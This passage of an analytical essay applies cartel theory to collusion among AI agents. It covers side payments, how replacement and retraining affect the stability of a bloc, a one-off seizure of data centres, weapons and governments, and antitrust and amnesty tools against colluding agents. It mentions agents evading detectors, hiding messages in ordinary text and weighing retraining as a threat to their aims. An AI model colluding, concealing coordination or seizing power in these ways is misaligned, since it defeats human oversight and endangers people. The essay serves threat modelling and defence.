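*A Common-Sense Case* describes a more radical commitment. The agents would build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mix of their goals, then hand it all their resources, after which none of them would be left to cheat. While they were building it, however, each agent would have a reason to sabotage the successor in its own favour. *A Common-Sense Case* acknowledges this problem but expects the agents to overcome it, since countries manage to conclude treaties and cryptography might help. But treaties have not been very reliable, particularly non-aggression pacts.

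Agents could make side payments in computing power, access or information. Information is the easiest to share because the giver keeps it too. An agent that spends its operator's money or computing budget is more likely to attract attention, and the operator can take back whatever the other agent received. Agents cannot transfer some rewards, such as a test score.

Agents may also deal with one another on thousands of tasks and threaten to stop cooperating on all of them after one breach. As with firms that meet in many markets, linking tasks in this way helps sustain cooperation only if, were each task treated separately, the threat would be stronger than necessary on some and too weak on others. The agents must also recognise each other across tasks, which an operator can prevent by changing their identifiers.

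### Replacement and the members' horizon

A developer can replace or retrain an agent much faster than a firm changes its owners. Suppose an agent gives next period's gain a weight of 0.99, and each period there is a 0.9 chance that the bloc's members continue unchanged. The discount factor is then 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. Four price-setting members need a discount factor of at least 0.75 to stay together with a one-period detection lag and at least 0.909 with a three-period lag, so this bloc would hold together only with the shorter lag.

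| Chance of continuing unchanged, per period | Discount factor | Longest detection lag that four members can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.743 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.891 | 2 periods |
| 0.95 | 0.941 | 4 periods |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 14 periods |

A bloc's stability depends partly on whether developers replace its members together or separately. If each of the four members separately has a 0.9 chance of continuing, the chance that all four do is about 0.66. A bloc that depended on every member would then have a discount factor of 0.65, which is too low to sustain it even with a one-period lag.

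The length of a period matters just as much. A 10 per cent chance of replacement in each period is high if the agents set prices every day. If a developer replaces all four agents together after about six months on average, the daily chance is about 0.6 per cent, and their cartel could survive a lag of 18 days. Frequent interaction can therefore offset a short working life. An announced retirement date is more disruptive than a random one, for the same reason that a cartel unravels if its members know exactly when an entrant will arrive.

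These calculations assume that an agent cares only about what happens while it is running. An agent that aims for a lasting result may accept being replaced by a successor with the same aim. New agents can also adopt the old ones' rules, as another set of OpenAI's agents did after 13 July.

Retraining is a greater threat to such an agent, because it could remove the agent's aim. An agent that expects retraining has less to lose by confessing, but also less to lose by trying to seize power immediately.

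### Outsiders and new generations

If a bloc refuses to do some kind of work, or charges too much for it, people can turn to other systems. Open-weight models are an obvious fringe, because their developers publish the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put these models four months behind the leading models in May 2026. A new vitamin plant takes far longer than four months to build, whereas people can start more copies of an existing model as soon as they have the hardware.

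This supply of outside models limits what a bloc can demand for ordinary work. It offers less protection if the bloc controls the data centres, if the outside models join for a share of the gain, or if the task needs abilities that only the leading models have. Four months could also be long enough for a single attack.

New generations of models can destabilise a bloc from within. A member that is about to receive a much more capable successor is like a rising power, since its promises today may not bind it later. In the earlier example of Powell's condition, a fight destroyed a fifth of what was at stake, and one broke out only if the chance of winning shifted by more than 25 percentage points. If agents could disable each other with a loss of only 5 per cent, a shift of just over 5 points would be enough.

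People can unintentionally give a bloc's members more reason to stay together. If people would notice a fight and shut down both sides, the members have a lot to lose by fighting. Agents could also avoid a sudden shift by sharing improvements or upgrading at the same time, provided they could influence when their developers released new versions.

### A seizure of power that happens once

If a group of agents took control of data centres, weapons and governments in one operation, a member that then seized everything for itself might face no later punishment. The agents would be in the position of Fearon's gunslingers, and some might refuse to start.

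Fear of betrayal would not deter every member, however. Suppose four equally strong agents could seize something worth 100, but expect to fight over it afterwards until one is left. If fighting destroys nothing, each has a one-in-four chance of getting 100, or 25 on average. An agent that cares only about the average would be as willing to join as if it were guaranteed 25. A weaker agent with a 5 per cent chance would expect only 5, so people could win it over with a reliable offer of more than 5.

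The bloc would also only need to hold together until people could no longer respond. Alliances often break up after they win, but by then it would be too late to help the people they had defeated.

### Carrying antitrust tools over to agents

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how people could adapt anti-cartel methods to AI agents. An operator could sanction an agent by lowering its reward during training, taking away some of its tools or excluding it from a market. The paper cites a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing algorithms received a penalty for charging more than the market average. Collusion almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

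Those algorithms kept learning, so each penalty changed what they did next. A lower score won't change the behavior of an agent that has finished training unless the agent cares about the score and can anticipate the penalty. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents may learn to evade the detector instead of giving up collusion, and that it can be very hard to trace a joint outcome to one agent. A developer could make a small change to a sanctioned model and release it under a new name. Penalties on the company that runs the agent would be harder to escape and would give the company a reason to look for collusion.

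Software agents are in some ways easier to audit than firms. Auditors can't rerun a cartel meeting, but they can copy an agent's state, change one thing and see what happens, as Tran and Yu did with pricing agents. The results are harder to interpret, because models with similar training may act alike without coordinating, so a pattern that would suggest collusion among firms may not suggest it among agents. Agents that do coordinate may also hide messages in ordinary text.

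Market designers could let agents make only secret, one-off offers, change their identities between dealings, and mix models from different developers. Experiments with mixed models have produced conflicting results on how much variety helps. Idowu and colleagues also recommend bringing in new agents, citing the French mobile phone market, where three operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012 and forced them to launch low-cost brands.

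They also recommend giving agents only delayed or combined information about what others did, so that agents cannot easily check who is cheating. This could backfire. It works if the agents would otherwise see everything, but when they act often and see only noisy signals of each other's actions, theory suggests that delaying information can help them collude. Hiding which agent did what is safer than delay, since it keeps members from singling out the cheater for punishment. Limits on communication also get in the way of useful teamwork and may stop an agent from reporting the others.

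### Would an agent trust an amnesty?

Idowu and colleagues describe a leniency rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing algorithms. An authority guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate. In the four-seller example, the first seller to cut would no longer lose 25 per period in a price war, so nothing would deter it. Each seller expects the others to cut, so they all compete from the start and the authority never has to pay. The rule works only if the sellers believe the authority would pay, and a guarantee of sales income would do little to influence an agent with a different goal.

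A firm that applies for amnesty can rely on published rules, lawyers and the competition authority's record in earlier cases. An agent usually has none of these. It cannot sue, its developer may retrain or delete it after it confesses, and it may suspect that the offer is a test. Some agents might also want things that people would be unwilling to promise, such as freedom from oversight.

In the earlier leniency example, with a fine of 45, a loyal member's position is worth about 96. A member that undercuts the others and confesses gets 100 if the authority honours the amnesty and 55 if it does not. The member must therefore be at least 91 per cent sure that the authority will keep its promise before confessing is the better choice. If the authority also offers the other members' fines as a reward, the member gets 235 if the authority keeps its promise, and needs to be only about 23 per cent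 sure that it will. A large reward can thus persuade an agent to confess even when it doubts the authority's promise, at least if the agent values the reward.

Developers could make their promises more believable by publishing the terms, letting an outside body hold the reward, and keeping their word in small cases first. For this to work, agents would have to learn about those cases, and successor agents would have to believe that the policy still applied to them.

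People would also need to check what an agent confessed. The lysine informant supplied recordings, and an agent could supply messages, passwords or the key to a hidden code. If the key turned apparently innocent text into a detailed plan, people could confirm the report without trusting the agent. An unsupported claim that a rival is plotting would be much weaker evidence, because agents may accuse competitors falsely to collect a reward. They might also take turns colluding and reporting, a problem Spagnolo identified in exploitable leniency programs.

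Pricing programs that habitually keep prices high without an agreement may have no internal record describing this as collusion, so they may have nothing to confess. An amnesty would not help people find such a group, but auditors could still detect it by forcing one seller to cut its price.
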